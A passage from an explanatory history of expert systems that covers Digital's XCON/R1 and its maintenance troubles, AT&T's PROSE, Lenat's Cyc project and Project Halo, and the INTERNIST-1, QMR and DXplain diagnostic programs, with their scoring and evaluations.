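After this rule fires, a regulator is available, so ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-7 fires next. Its conditions are the same except that it requires a regulator, and it puts the power supply and the regulator in the cabinet. The space is then full, so neither rule can fire again for this adaptor. The December order had two unibus adaptors but only one H7101, and R1 added a second.

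A more general rule, ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-2, also matched the situation. It installs a power supply without a regulator for any module of the same broad class. It didn't fire because R1's inference engine selected the more specific rule when two rules matched and one used all the facts the other used plus others.

The engine used the same preference to decide when to leave a subtask. Every rule began by testing which subtask, or context, was active. R1 had 84 contexts for configuration, with about eight rules each. One rule in each context had no other conditions, so it was the most general and fired only when none of the others could. It then closed the context. R1 had no description of what any context was for, and McDermott called their names "bare symbols".

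R1's rules were also harder to read than MYCIN's. McDermott wrote them in a programming language called OPS4, and he admitted an OPS4 rule looked "only remotely like its English equivalent". Anyone who didn't know OPS4 needed a person to translate. Digital's experts therefore looked for errors in R1's diagrams, and McDermott worked out which rule had caused each one.

### From 250 rules to more than 10,000

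The first version, which McDermott demonstrated in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. To extend it, he had to find the exceptions. The experts explained their work in the form "in this subtask, do this, unless", but they could not list the exceptions when he asked, and assured him that they had told him everything relevant. When they saw mistakes in R1's output, they asked how it could have done that and supplied a condition that now seemed obvious. McDermott would then copy the faulty rule and add the condition to one copy.

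By September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules. In *The Formative Years* (1981), McDermott remarked that R1 had needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

Stephen Polit of Digital gave later rule counts in *R1 And Beyond* (1985). It is the edited text of a 1983 talk, so his latest count could date from any time from 1983 to 1985. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gave a total after seven years of growth. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) cited a count above 10,000 from *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989), the company's own account, by Barker and O'Connor.

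| Date | Number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1980 | 772 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | about 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | about 850 | McDermott |
| About a year after Digital received the program in 1980 | about 1,000 | Polit |
| 1983–85 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| 1989 | over 10,000 | Barker and O'Connor, cited by Doorenbos and colleagues |

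The number of rules dropped in 1980 when McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5, a newer version of its language. About 100 rules that tested whether R1 had reached a goal were unnecessary, and OPS5 made another 50 redundant. The team removed about 150 more by merging duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the method. McDermott was surprised that so many could be removed. He concluded that adding knowledge bit by bit is unavoidable in such a field but makes the knowledge base "convoluted", and he expected R1 to need rewriting again.

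Some of the growth that followed came from demands nobody had foreseen. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 always added missing parts to incomplete orders, which was one of the main things McDermott had built it to do. The factory preferred to assemble what it could and ask the customer about the rest. R1 therefore had to configure each incomplete order, about a fifth of the total, twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that needed them. That took about 50 new rules. Handling customers' special requirements took another 100, planning the room layout took 100, and filling gaps that users had reported took roughly 100 more.

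### Accuracy and savings

In October and November 1979, six experts checked R1's plans for 50 orders, spending about an hour on most of them. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in finer detail than human configurers normally worked out. By April 1980, experts had checked its plans for more than 300 further orders and found nine unacceptable, a success rate of about 97%.

The rest of 1980 looked much worse. From May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The problems divided roughly evenly among wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, input mistakes, and reports from confused staff when R1 was right. If each report concerned one problem, wrong or missing rules affected about 16% of orders. People at Digital had expected R1 to be configuring at least 90% of orders correctly by then, and many were disturbed. McDermott attributed the results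 to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The rewritten program was also new, and Digital was introducing it in all its US assembly plants, which may have contributed.

McDermott worried that managers thought of R1 as a program, which they could expect to be free of bugs one day, rather than as an expert, which would always make some mistakes and never be finished.

Later figures are less well documented. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University course page, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. According to a text from the University of Auckland, Digital claimed that the system saved it about $40 million a year by avoiding mistakes, but the system also cost the company many millions. The two savings estimates may refer to different years or different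 kinds of saving. It's also unclear whether either accounts for maintenance, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

### Why rules became harder to add

In 1980 McDermott named ease of extension as one of the project's two main lessons. He had good evidence at the time. For example, adding rules for customers' special requirements had required virtually no changes to existing rules. By 1987, however, Soloway and colleagues reported that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change.

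One difficulty was that XCON's rules affected each other indirectly, without calling each other by name. A rule added, changed or deleted facts in working memory, the shared store of facts about the current order, and any rule in the active context might then match the result. In 1980, the store held about 500 items during an average run. Anyone adding a rule had to know which other rules would produce the facts it needed and which would respond to the facts it added. McDermott found that harmful side effects were rare and usually stayed within one context, but he was then working with fewer than 800 rules and had built most of the program himself.

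The order of events was also implicit in the rules' conditions. Suppose a maintainer adds a condition to ASSIGN-POWER-SUPPLY-7 that is slightly too strict. The rule will no longer match on some customer orders, so the general rule will fire instead and install the power supply without its regulator. Each rule still looks sensible on its own, and someone can find the mistake only by comparing the two. A missing rule is just as easy to overlook, because R1 closed a subtask whenever no other rule matched, even if the work was incomplete.

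Testing could easily miss such mistakes. Of the rules McDermott tracked over 20 sample orders, about a third fired on every order and another third never fired. He suspected that 200 orders would have used nearly all of them, but a faulty rule for a rare combination of parts could still go unnoticed for a long time.

The products kept changing, and about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed each year, or roughly 60 a week. The people making the changes needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. Digital later set up a training programme with a 14-week course in AI followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

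Computers handled large numbers of rules much better than people did. Doorenbos and colleagues tested Dispatcher-Soar, a program that worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organisation. It began with 1,819 rules and learned another 10,112 from its own problem-solving. The work of matching rules to facts did not increase, but each decision took about a third longer by the end, for reasons the researchers could not identify. The program learned most of its rules itself, so nobody had to understand them all. Nearly all other rule-based systems were far smaller than XCON, and most still had only hundreds of rules in 1992.

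### RIME and PROSE

Digital responded by starting to write XCON's successor in RIME, a new rule-based language. The product knowledge had become too complex for any one person, so the developers also divided the rules into modules to let each maintainer specialise. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain, but Digital was still writing it, so they didn't have several years of maintenance records to compare with the old version's. The later count of more than 10,000 rules indicates that the total kept growing, but doesn't show whether each change became easier to make.

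AT&T, the American telephone company, moved away from the production rules that XCON used. In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) described PROSE, a program for configuring telephone equipment. They cited the cost of maintaining XCON's rules as the most serious drawback of its approach, and some of AT&T's products were changing almost as fast as Digital's.

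The developers of PROSE wrote its product knowledge in C-Classic, a frame-based language. A frame describes a kind of thing and the values its properties can have. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots, shared by boards that carry signals and boards that monitor them. The shelf's frame limits the number of signal boards to seven minus the number of monitoring boards. If a customer wants two monitoring boards, up to five signal boards fit, and C-Classic detects a contradiction if the customer requests six.

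The statement about slots is true of the shelf at every stage of the work, so PROSE could use it both to generate a configuration from a customer's needs and to check one the customer had drawn up. An XCON rule, by contrast, applied only in its own subtask, which illustrates McCarthy's complaint that a rule ties a fact to one use. C-Classic also flagged many inconsistencies when developers compiled the knowledge base, before an order could expose them. Wright and colleagues found that product experts from various backgrounds could understand the descriptions with a little help.

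C-Classic achieved this partly by omitting "not" and a full version of "or", which its designers left out to keep automatic reasoning fast enough to use. PROSE also needed some simple forward-chaining rules. Wright and colleagues reported no major problems with these limits for AT&T's products. Before PROSE, people took seven to fourteen days to get the specifications for one product to the factory, while PROSE could deliver a valid order at the push of a button.

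### The boom and the slow end

XCON's success helped start a boom. Polit recalled that around 1982 the popular press took up AI and some American corporations became interested in expert systems. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, estimates investment in 1985 alone at about $1 billion, a typical figure. IBM, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use, and specialist companies such as Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp sold advice and tools.

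Their main tools were shells, which are inference engines sold with an empty knowledge base. The buyer still had to collect the knowledge and write it down, which accounted for most of the cost of an expert system. Shells had looked like a product for every industry because MYCIN's builders had shown that one engine could serve several fields, but according to Senator, customers wanted finished systems for their own line of business.

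Other companies, including Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, sold computers designed to run LISP, the language of most AI research. General-purpose workstations from firms such as Sun had many more buyers and soon overtook them. Ordinary personal computers could also run shells by then, so the decline of LISP machines is little evidence of whether rules were useful.

Accounts of how widely companies used expert systems conflict. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, used them in daily business. Yet in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) called their program for preparing astronomers' requests for scheduling one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to become operational. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, someone involved with AI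 companies in the 1980s recalls a business that never grew very large but attracted undue attention. The two-thirds figure may include many small programs and trials.

Interest had faded by the early 1990s, but the four tool companies lasted longer. The British firm Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and Inference Corporation was sold in 1999. Teknowledge spun off its government business, which later became part of Lockheed Martin, and closed sometime between 2007 and 2010. IntelliCorp moved its main tool to personal computers and sold its assets to the software company Tricentis in 2019.

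### Failed technology or ordinary software

Senator writes that people came to see expert systems as a "failed technology" because the systems were brittle, lacked common sense, could not learn, handled uncertainty badly and cost a lot to build and maintain. Some of these faults followed from choices that made the programs practical. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted that programs which reasoned in very small steps were usually too slow for large real-world problems and existed only in research. Systems that relied on experts' ready-made tactics were faster, but had little to fall back on when the tactics did not fit a problem.

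Expert systems also often did only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so automating it would not have saved doctors much work. In large companies, where many people handle the same order or booking, the central technology was the database, and an expert system that was not connected to it was of limited use.

Senator also observes that rules survived by becoming part of such software. Oracle and other database systems added rule processing as a feature. Inference Corporation based its tool ART on OPS5, the language behind R1, and ART influenced CLIPS, a rule engine that NASA developed in the mid-1980s. Among papers about working AI applications, six of 30 at a 1989 conference had the word "expert" in their titles, compared with one of 17 in 1995. These counts reflect the use of the name more than the use of the technique, because,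 as Senator notes, people avoid unfashionable terms when funding is scarce.

Digital used and extended XCON for about a decade, so XCON did not fail, though the business of selling empty shells and special machines can fairly be said to have failed. The inference engine was easy to keep because other software can include it. The larger hope was that experts could keep adding readable rules to a growing body of knowledge. XCON came closest to achieving this, with a trained staff who rewrote about half of the rules every year.

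## Cyc: writing down common sense by hand

XCON's rules covered one company's products, and keeping them up to date took a trained staff. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a much larger project to write down what almost everybody knows, for example that people can't be in two places at once. The program, Cyc, took its name from "encyclopedia". Lenat expected that after about ten years of people entering such knowledge by hand, the program could learn the rest by reading. He worked on Cyc until his death in 2023.

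### Why expert systems break

Two of Lenat's earlier programs had run out of things to discover. AM, which he wrote for his doctorate in 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 rules for developing them. It arrived at the natural numbers and the primes, then drifted into trivial arithmetic. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new rules for making discoveries. Its spaceship designs won a war-game tournament two years running, but it too stopped making discoveries unless Lenat kept adding rules. He concluded that a program can't go on learning unless it already knows a great deal.

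In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that expert systems also lacked everyday knowledge. When a doctor's specialised knowledge does not fit a case, the doctor can fall back on facts about the world, common sense and comparisons with other fields, such as treating an infection as an invasion to contain. An expert system cannot. They argued that a large store of everyday knowledge would make programs less brittle. It would also ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because people learn most new things by relating them to what they already know.

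One of Lenat's examples of brittleness was a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If a user reports that a rusty car has reddish spots, the program may diagnose the car with measles. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, lists some of the knowledge such a program lacks, including "Wet metal may rust" and "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

Lenat and his co-authors also discussed a medical rule that concludes a patient has X if a doctor asks "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes. The rule fails when a patient lies. The builder can add an exception for embarrassing conditions, but has to list them all and revise the list as attitudes change. People find the rule sensible because they already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program lacks this knowledge, so the rule could just as well read "If the result of F083(A,B,C) was D, then conclude F002(B,C)".

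Their remedy was to make the expert connect each new term to concepts already in the knowledge base. They sketched how Cyc could then work out the exceptions for itself:

1. The expert has said only that asking in an interview is a kind of querying.
2. The knowledge base describes querying as a combination of two-way communication and remembering.
3. It also lists what these need in order to succeed. The listener has to understand the message, the speaker has to want to convey it, and the person remembering has to remember accurately.
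4. Cyc reverses each requirement for each person, which gives six ways for the rule to fail. For example, the patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth.

Cyc could also discard unlikely exceptions. One of the six was that the doctor did not really want to ask the question, which is improbable because doctors provide a service to patients. Cyc can use these connections to reason about a case that goes wrong, which it could not do with the isolated rule alone.

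### Ten years and an encyclopedia

Lenat and colleagues thought that people would have to encode all the world's knowledge down to some level of detail, and that "there is no way to finesse this". They planned to start with about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Between 10 and 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so, each time copying the entry for a similar article and changing the details, such as turning the entry for lions into one for tigers. At one paragraph per person per day, this stage would take about 150 person-years.

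The first article they tried was a three-sentence description of coke, the fuel. According to the article, coke is hard, grey and porous, is made by heating coal without air, and helps extract metals from ores. It did not explain why anybody would turn coal into coke. Readers have to know already that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients.

Even simple sentences were hard to translate. "Grebes have small wings" could mean six different things, including that the wings are short compared with a metre stick or short compared with the rest of the bird. In the encyclopedia, the sentence meant that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds. The team created a separate relation for each meaning.

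In longer articles, readers needed some of the missing knowledge to connect one sentence to the next. In one pair of sentences that the team studied, Napoleon died on St Helena and Wellington was saddened. To infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news, a reader has to know that people must be alive to be sad, that news of famous people travels, and that an old enemy would take an interest. By about 1990 the team had therefore stopped encoding what encyclopedias contain and was concentrating on what their writers assume readers already know.

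When the Cyc team wrote its 1985 plan, each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts. The team expected to need only about one new concept for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They wrote that it would be time to rethink the entire project if representing all 400 kinds of article was not within reach after a few years.

### Assertions, contexts and reasoners

Cyc's first version used frames, like AT&T's PROSE. Around 1990 the team moved to CycL, a formal language based on logic, because people also reason about statements, such as what one person believes another person intends. Here are two statements in CycL, slightly simplified:

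```
(isa Manitoba CanadianProvince)

(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince)
         (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))
```

The first statement means that Manitoba is a Canadian province, and the second means that every Canadian province is a political subdivision of Canada. Cyc can conclude from these that Manitoba is a political subdivision of Canada and print both statements as its reasons.

Each such statement is an assertion. According to *The Cyc Knowledge Base*, a description of the system, assertions include both simple facts and rules, and the team thought of the whole collection as a "sea of assertions". Many are as plain as this one, which a Cognitive World column gives in English: "If you own something, you own all its parts."

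Writing assertions takes more thought than reading them. To represent "John gave Mary a book", an engineer might create a relation with places for the giver, the receiver and the gift, but not for the date. Cyc instead has an entry for the event and records each detail in a separate assertion, so people can always add more details.

Cyc's ontology, its organised list of concepts, starts with "Thing" and branches into ever narrower categories. This structure saves a lot of writing. Once someone has entered about 10,000 facts about which groups of animals and plants contain which others, it would take about 100 million more assertions to state that no mouse is a moose, and so on for every such pair. With one rule, Cyc can instead treat any two groups as having no members in common unless one is known to contain the other.

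Cycorp, the company Lenat formed in 1995 to continue the project, employed botanists, but it wanted to know what other people believe about plants rather than what experts know. Botanists classify bananas as berries, for example, but shoppers don't. A contradiction like this is disastrous in an ordinary logical system, because any conclusion follows from it. Cyc separates such beliefs into microtheories, which are bundles of assertions that hold in a particular context. A microtheory can also inherit assertions from a more general one. Christian and Islamic microtheories can disagree about whether God has a son, for example, while both inherit the assertion that Abraham was a prophet.

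By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy, and a trained engineer could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

CycL's expressiveness also made reasoning harder. No program can derive every valid conclusion in a logic this rich, so Lenat gave up on completeness and tried to make the common kinds of reasoning fast. His team wrote specialised reasoning modules, each for one type of question. A module for categories with no members in common, for instance, can go straight to the few rules it needs without searching millions of assertions. When Cyc took too long over a problem, the staff would ask a human expert for a shortcut and sometimes turn it into a new module. The modules share partial results through a common workspace. Cyc had two modules in 1986, 20 by 1990 and eventually more than 1,100. By 2007 the team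 had found that Cyc ran faster without its most general reasoner, and in 2010 they switched that reasoner off permanently.

Most of the modules work on assertions translated into forms that suit fast calculation. Cyc's explanations, unlike the houseplant adviser's, are therefore faithful only if the translation is right.

### Forecasts and totals

Lenat repeatedly compared the project to priming a pump: people would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc had enough to acquire more by itself. Although his forecasts were more confident, Lenat (1995) recalled starting the work with "little chance of success" but no alternative except to try.

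| Year | Assertions in Cyc | Forecast at the time |
|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | Cyc would be ready to learn by reading by 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, after re-entry in the new language | Cyc would start learning by reading and discovery within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person |
| 2015 | 15 million | The pump was 95% primed |

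In *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Lenat spoke of "the doneness of Cyc". The knowledge base kept growing, and people kept checking each assertion by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

That is more than 13 times the 150 person-years in the original plan, although the comparison is rough because the plan's figure covered only copying and editing encyclopedia articles. Each assertion cost about $7 on average.

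This average combines rules, which were slow to write, with facts, which were much quicker. Lenat's team estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to get it out of somebody's head and test it. At that rate, 30 million rules would have taken about 20,000 person-years, ten times the actual total, so most of the assertions must have been much easier. For a database on terrorism that Cycorp built in the 2000s, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 facts an hour, such as the year a group was founded. The number of assertions is therefore a poor measure of how much common sense Cyc contains.

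### Project Halo

Few outsiders have tested Cyc. The best-documented test is Project Halo, whose results came out in 2004. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences and explain its answers. For the pilot, it hired three teams to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook: one from Cycorp, one from the German firm Ontoprise, and one led by SRI International, a Californian research institute, with help from Boeing and the University of Texas.

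The teams had four months and 50 sample questions. Vulcan then locked their systems on its own computers and released an exam of 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement test, which American school students take for university credit. Half were multiple choice and half required written answers. The systems did not have to understand English, so the teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that they had not added hints. Three chemistry professors each gave every answer one mark for correctness and another for the quality of its explanation.

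All three systems did better than Vulcan had expected. Most of the professors' marks for correctness were above 40%, which is comparable to a grade of 3 out of 5. The average grade for human candidates was 2.82. SRI came slightly ahead of Ontoprise, and Ontoprise slightly ahead of Cycorp.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as Ontoprise's or SRI's, but the evaluators found no measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. Ontoprise had started from nothing, and its engineers had learned the chemistry as they went. SRI did best on the part of the exam that required some common sense.

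The systems differed in other ways too, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of general knowledge. SRI had four chemists condense the textbook into 35 pages of laws and terms before the engineers encoded it. Cycorp scored just over 50% on the multiple-choice section, against about 70% for the others, partly because its system sometimes gave more than one letter as the answer. The exam mainly tested chemistry, so the result is weak evidence of how well Cyc handled everyday knowledge, but it is evidence against Lenat's claim that a large store of general knowledge would make expert systems better at their own subjects.

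Cyc's explanations received the lowest marks. Cyc could automatically put any step of its reasoning into readable English, but it included so many steps that the explanations were hard to follow, and some ran to more than 16 pages. The professors who graded them rarely found mistakes, but one commented that the "calculations are correct but once again buried". SRI and Ontoprise had people write templates for the important steps, and the professors found the resulting explanations easier to follow.

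All three systems failed some questions. They could not explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of it, because they had the relevant knowledge but no method for comparing the two. Another question was to find the pH of an extremely dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and to say whether the value was acceptable. The usual formula gives about 7.4, which would make the solution slightly alkaline. A student can see that this is impossible for an acid and realise that the formula ignores the hydrogen ions from the water. The systems could apply the formula but could not reason about why it had failed.

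Encoding the material cost each team about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. Vulcan concluded that the cost would have to fall a lot before anyone could build a Digital Aristotle.

### Failure or lack of evidence

Liu judged Cyc a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Cyc never learned to read well enough to teach itself. In a 2006 experiment that combined several methods of extracting knowledge from text, reviewers found only about half of the resulting sentences correct. Liu also argued that Cyc's known commercial uses were ordinary database and expert-system work that Oracle or IBM could have done. In unverified online accounts, some former employees say that programmers often hand-coded answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles.

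Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works on common-sense reasoning, was more sympathetic to Lenat's approach. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in 2015 that outsiders could not tell what Cyc had achieved. Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation and few examples of common-sense reasoning, and it was unclear how much of the knowledge base dealt with common sense. In 2016 Davis wrote that AI researchers generally regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and suggested that Cycorp choose any task it liked and show Cyc doing it well.

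The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that any number of assertions would be enough. He argued that everyday understanding consists largely of skills that depend on having a body and growing up among other people. We know what chairs are from sitting on them, and they would be useless to us if our knees bent backwards. People draw on this skill when they state facts about chairs, and each fact needs further facts to settle when it applies. Lenat dismissed this objection and regarded the emphasis on bodies as mysticism.

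Supporters of Cyc can point to customers such as the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, all named in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. In the same article, Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the team who later worked at Google, credits Cyc with techniques for representing context and reasoning on a large scale that have since touched most people's lives. MIT Technology Review described a case in which Cyc flagged possible insider trading. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc inferred that they knew each other.

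Lenat's best evidence for reuse came from the Cleveland Clinic, where Cyc helped doctors find patients for heart research. A doctor could type a phrase describing the patients, choose among Cyc's interpretations and get a database query. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions used to answer questions were already in Cyc. If so, the general knowledge saved work. But nobody outside Cycorp has compared the system with one built from scratch, and in Project Halo a team that started from scratch did slightly better than Cycorp.

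Commercial secrecy makes the question hard to settle. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc, a free subset, in 2017, and a version for researchers disappeared around 2019. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, called Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation" and thought the biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. The company's survival for three decades shows that customers found its work useful, but Lenat was aiming for much more than that.

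In his last year, Lenat worked with Marcus on a long account of what he had learned. According to PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, a shortened version came out a month before he died. It proposed combining Cyc with language models. A language model could translate English into CycL and suggest new assertions, while Cyc could check the model's answers and supply step-by-step reasons. Lenat had always held that a program would need a large store of common sense before it could understand ordinary text. He and Marcus now conceded that chatbots, which had started without one, often understood ordinary text better than Cyc did.

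Cycorp continued to operate after Lenat died in August 2023. In 2025 Liu found that it still relied on commercial contracts and found no sign that Cyc had begun to learn by itself. After Lenat's death, the code for AM and EURISKO, which he had described as lost, turned up in a Stanford backup protected by his password.

### Learning common sense from text

For 40 years Lenat dismissed attempts to learn common sense from data as hoping for a free lunch. Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) still contrasted Cyc with machine learning, arguing that machine learning finds correlations but not causes, needs a lot of data and can't explain its results.

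Lenat often proposed the Winograd schema challenge as a test of real understanding. It consists of pairs of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one example, councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. If the word "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead. Grammar doesn't show which group is meant, so the reader has to know something about councils and protests. Cycorp never published a score for Cyc, but by 2019 language models trained further on such puzzles were solving more than 90% of them. Davis and Marcus later joined three colleagues in declaring the challenge defeated.

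Language models of 2025 and 2026 also handle new puzzles that a user makes up on the spot, although memorised examples could partly explain a high score on a small, well-known set. They don't diagnose cars with measles, and they can explain why Wellington must have outlived Napoleon. If a user asks when a patient's "yes" to a doctor might be wrong, the models readily list the exceptions that Lenat and colleagues took four steps to derive, and others too. They still make mistakes, some of them odd, but the claim that a system cannot acquire common sense unless people first write it down is no longer tenable.

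Lenat was right that writers leave out what everyone knows, but their text still reflects it. Writers rarely state that the dead don't hear news, but in millions of stories and reports, people stop reacting to events once they have died. A language model predicts such text better if its weights capture this regularity. The success of language models also weakens the strongest form of Dreyfus's argument, because the models have no bodies, although they learned from text written by people who do.

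Cycorp's complaint about the amount of data has held up, because language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Part of its complaint about explanations has held up too. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it. Its engineers had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape. They could trace the mistake to a particular assertion and add what was missing. A language model is much less likely to make this mistake, but if one does, engineers have no written assertion to correct.

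## DXplain and language models on the same patients

DXplain is a diagnostic expert system that Massachusetts General Hospital began developing in 1984 and still runs. A doctor enters a patient's findings (symptoms, physical signs and test results) and gets a ranked list of diseases that might explain them. Because it was still in use when language models arrived, researchers could test both on the same patients. They published the results in 2025.

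### Diseases as lists of findings

DXplain's method resembles that of INTERNIST-1, an earlier program from the University of Pittsburgh. Jack Myers, a physician known nationally for solving hard cases, started it in the early 1970s with the computer scientist Harry Pople. They wanted it to cover all of internal medicine, whereas MYCIN dealt with a few kinds of infection.

Their first program reasoned from anatomy and the mechanisms of disease. According to Myers, in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, it was very slow and often got stuck in loops. They replaced it with a program that stored a profile of each disease, which is a list of the findings that can occur in it. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe three kinds of rating:

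- Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding suggests the disease. A 5 means that the finding practically proves it.
- Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding.
- Import, from 1 to 5, is how badly a finding needs an explanation, whatever the disease. A hugely enlarged spleen has an import of 5 and loss of appetite an import of 1.

In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, fever has a frequency of 4 but an evoking strength of 0. Most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do people with many other illnesses.

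DXplain also has two numbers for each disease-finding pair and an importance rating for each finding. According to Massachusetts General Hospital, it also rates how common each disease is and how much harm overlooking it could cause.

### Scoring two diseases

Suppose a student has a fever, a sore throat and an enlarged spleen, but no cough. INTERNIST-1 gives a disease points for each finding it explains: 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 for evoking strengths from 0 to 5. If the patient lacks a finding on the disease's profile, the disease loses 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 points, depending on the frequency. If the patient has a finding that is not on the profile, the disease loses 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 points, depending on the import. With invented ratings, glandular fever and influenza score as follows:

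| Finding | Glandular fever | Influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | strength 1: +4 | strength 1: +4 |
| Sore throat | strength 2: +10 | strength 1: +4 |
| Enlarged spleen | strength 2: +10 | not on profile, import 4: −20 |
| No cough | frequency 1: −1 | frequency 4: −15 |
| Total | 23 | −27 |

Glandular fever leads by 50 points, but INTERNIST-1 accepts a diagnosis only when the leading disease is at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor. When the lead is 46 to 89 points, the program asks about findings that would strongly suggest the leading disease, so here it might ask for an antibody test. If a positive result has an evoking strength of 4 for glandular fever, that disease gains 40 points. If the result is missing from the influenza profile and has an import of 3, influenza loses 10 points. The lead is then 100, and the program concludes that the student has glandular fever.

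If the glandular fever profile had not listed an enlarged spleen, the disease would have lost 20 points for that finding instead of gaining 10. Its lead after the antibody test would then have been only 70, too small for a diagnosis. Myers considered the need for complete and accurate profiles the main lesson of the project's first decade.

The scoring also counted related findings twice. People with high levels of the pigment bilirubin in their blood usually have it in their urine too, and a disease that explained both got points for both. This double counting favoured the most common explanation.

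Contributors took the frequencies from published cases, but the evoking strengths came mainly from the judgement of Myers and other senior doctors. Heckerman and Miller, in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, considered two ways to interpret an evoking strength as a probability, one based on its definition and the other on how the scoring used it. They designed an experiment to test whether either was valid. The number was easy to read but, as with MYCIN's certainty factors, even experts were unsure exactly what it meant.

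In the 1982 evaluation, INTERNIST-1 analysed 19 difficult published cases with 43 major diagnoses between them. It got 25 right, compared with 28 for the hospital doctors who had treated the patients and 35 for the experts who had discussed the cases. Miller and colleagues considered 42 cases but excluded 23 because the knowledge base lacked at least one of the diagnoses, which the program therefore could not have found.

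### Weeks of reading for one profile

Writing a disease profile usually took two to four weeks of full-time work. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how a contributor, often a senior medical student, read textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles. A finding went into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. The average profile had 85 findings. The contributor consulted specialists about gaps and contradictions, and Myers's team then reviewed the profile in a seminar. Building and maintaining the knowledge base took about 50 person-years.

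Disease profiles went out of date slowly. Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1–3% a year, compared with about half of XCON's rules. Clinical experts at seven sites also wrote very similar profiles when given the same 109 articles about one kind of kidney abscess.

The profiles could not represent the order, severity or causes of symptoms well. Pople designed a successor to INTERNIST-1 that could, but it needed far more detailed knowledge. Myers had already spent ten years on the profiles and said he could not spend another hundred.

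Miller and Myers kept the existing profiles and built Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. A consultation with INTERNIST-1 took 60 to 90 minutes, but QMR could answer narrower questions, such as which findings would best confirm a suspicion of lupus, in seconds or minutes.

By the 1990s several such programs were on sale. In *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1994), Berner, Webster and colleagues tested DXplain, QMR, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases that ten specialists had prepared from real patients. The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, and no program was best on every measure. Only 19–37% of the programs' suggestions were relevant on average, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses the specialists considered reasonable. However, each program added about two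 relevant diagnoses per case that the specialists had not thought of. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited doctors who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest.

### Thirty-six difficult cases

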